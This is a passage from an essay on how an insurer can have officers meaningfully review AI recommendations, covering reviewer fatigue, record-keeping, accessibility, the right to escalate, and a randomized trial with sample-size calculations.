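Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers, auditing long runs of approvals, and showing reviewers how their approval rate has changed, together with any defects found later. Frequent rotation, however, keeps reviewers from learning what normal work looks like in any one area. Long runs of approvals are weak evidence of careless review when the system is usually right. If 2% of recommendations are wrong, a reviewer who never makes a mistake still has a 36% chance of approving every file in a given batch of 50.

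Fatigue is a more immediate problem. Agarwal and colleagues built a theory of code review from articles and forum posts by practitioners, one of whom wrote, "After a few hours reading through AI-generated code, I'm more drained". In the theory, a higher load makes reviews shallower and also lowers reviewers' motivation, which makes reviews even shallower. Shallow reviews then limit the skill reviewers need for later ones. Agarwal and colleagues haven't tested these links, but they give an insurer good reason to add the three hours of staff time rather than fit the checks into the existing day.

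### Records, access and the authority to refuse

A check records what an officer thought before she saw the recommendation, what she doubted and when she deferred to it, so it reveals more about her than a timestamp does. The insurer needs these answers to examine a disputed decision, but it doesn't need to log her keystrokes or film her. It should tell officers who can read their answers and how long it will keep them. It also shouldn't use individual answers to decide pay, or officers will write whatever sounds safest.

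Some officers will need the check adapted. A ten-minute limit like PR Quiz's default could fail someone who uses a screen reader, has dyslexia or is working in a second language, even if she understands the case. Officers should be able to speak their answers, and a comparison of two judgements shouldn't rely on colour alone. A ban on AI help during the questions shouldn't cover dictation or software that reads text aloud. If an officer needs six minutes per check instead of four, her 22 checks a day will take 44 minutes longer, and her target for finished files should fall accordingly.

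The worst outcome for an officer is to understand the problem and be unable to act on it. Suppose she answers, "Step 3. I couldn't confirm whether the patient attended another clinic." A phone call would settle it, but she has 90 files left and approves the denial. If the patient appeals, her answer proves that she knew about the weakness, so the check leaves her to blame for a decision she made because the insurer gave her too little time.

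An open-source maintainer can leave a doubtful change waiting for months, but an employee can refuse only if her employer lets her. The insurer should therefore count an escalated file as finished work, set no limit on escalations, and record the employee's workload next to her answer. Whoever sets the daily target should be held responsible when a rushed decision goes wrong.

### A trial an insurer could run

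A large insurer can test whether the process catches more errors:

1. It assigns officers at random to three groups. One reviews as usual, one gets four extra minutes on selected files but no questions, and one follows the full process on the same kinds of files.
2. It plants the same kinds of errors at the same rate in all three groups, both in the selected files and in the rest.
3. Senior officers who don't know which group a file came from decide a random sample of files again.
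4. The insurer compares the share of planted and real errors each group caught, the share of sound files it wrongly flagged, and the total time, including marking and escalations.
5. It continues for several months and compares the first weeks with the last.

The second group is needed because extra time might help by itself, and the insurer could otherwise credit the questions with an improvement that came from the four extra minutes. The insurer should assign officers, not individual files, to the groups, because an officer who gets questions on some of her files may read the others differently too.

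The trial needs more people than one might expect. Suppose officers catch 60% of planted errors now, and the insurer wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 70%. If every result were independent, about 353 planted errors per group would be enough. But results from one officer tend to resemble each other, so the insurer has to multiply that number by:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of planted errors each officer sees, and ρ (rho) measures how similar one officer's results are to each other. With 20 errors per officer and a ρ of 0.1, the multiplier is 2.9. Each group then needs about 1,023 planted errors, or 52 officers, for a total of 156 officers across all three groups. An insurer with only 40 officers could drop the extra-time group, but it could then reliably detect only differences of about 16 percentage points or more.

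Real errors will be scarcer than planted ones. If 2% of recommendations are wrong, deciding 1,000 files again in each group will turn up only about 20 real errors per group. That is too few for a precise comparison, but enough for a rough check on the results from planted errors. If a group does much better on planted errors and no better on real ones, its officers may have learned to recognise the plants.

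The planted errors in files without a check matter most for estimating how many hours of checking it takes to catch one more error. At a 2% error rate, the 44 checked files contain about one wrong recommendation a day. If the checks raise detection by 10 percentage points only on those files, the insurer catches one more error every 11 working days, which takes about 33 hours of checking. If the officers become equally careful with all 500 files, it catches one more every day, for about three hours of checking. High-risk files may contain more errors than average, and more harmful ones, so the insurer should use its own figures. Before the trial starts, it should also decide how many hours of checking it will accept to prevent one wrong denial.
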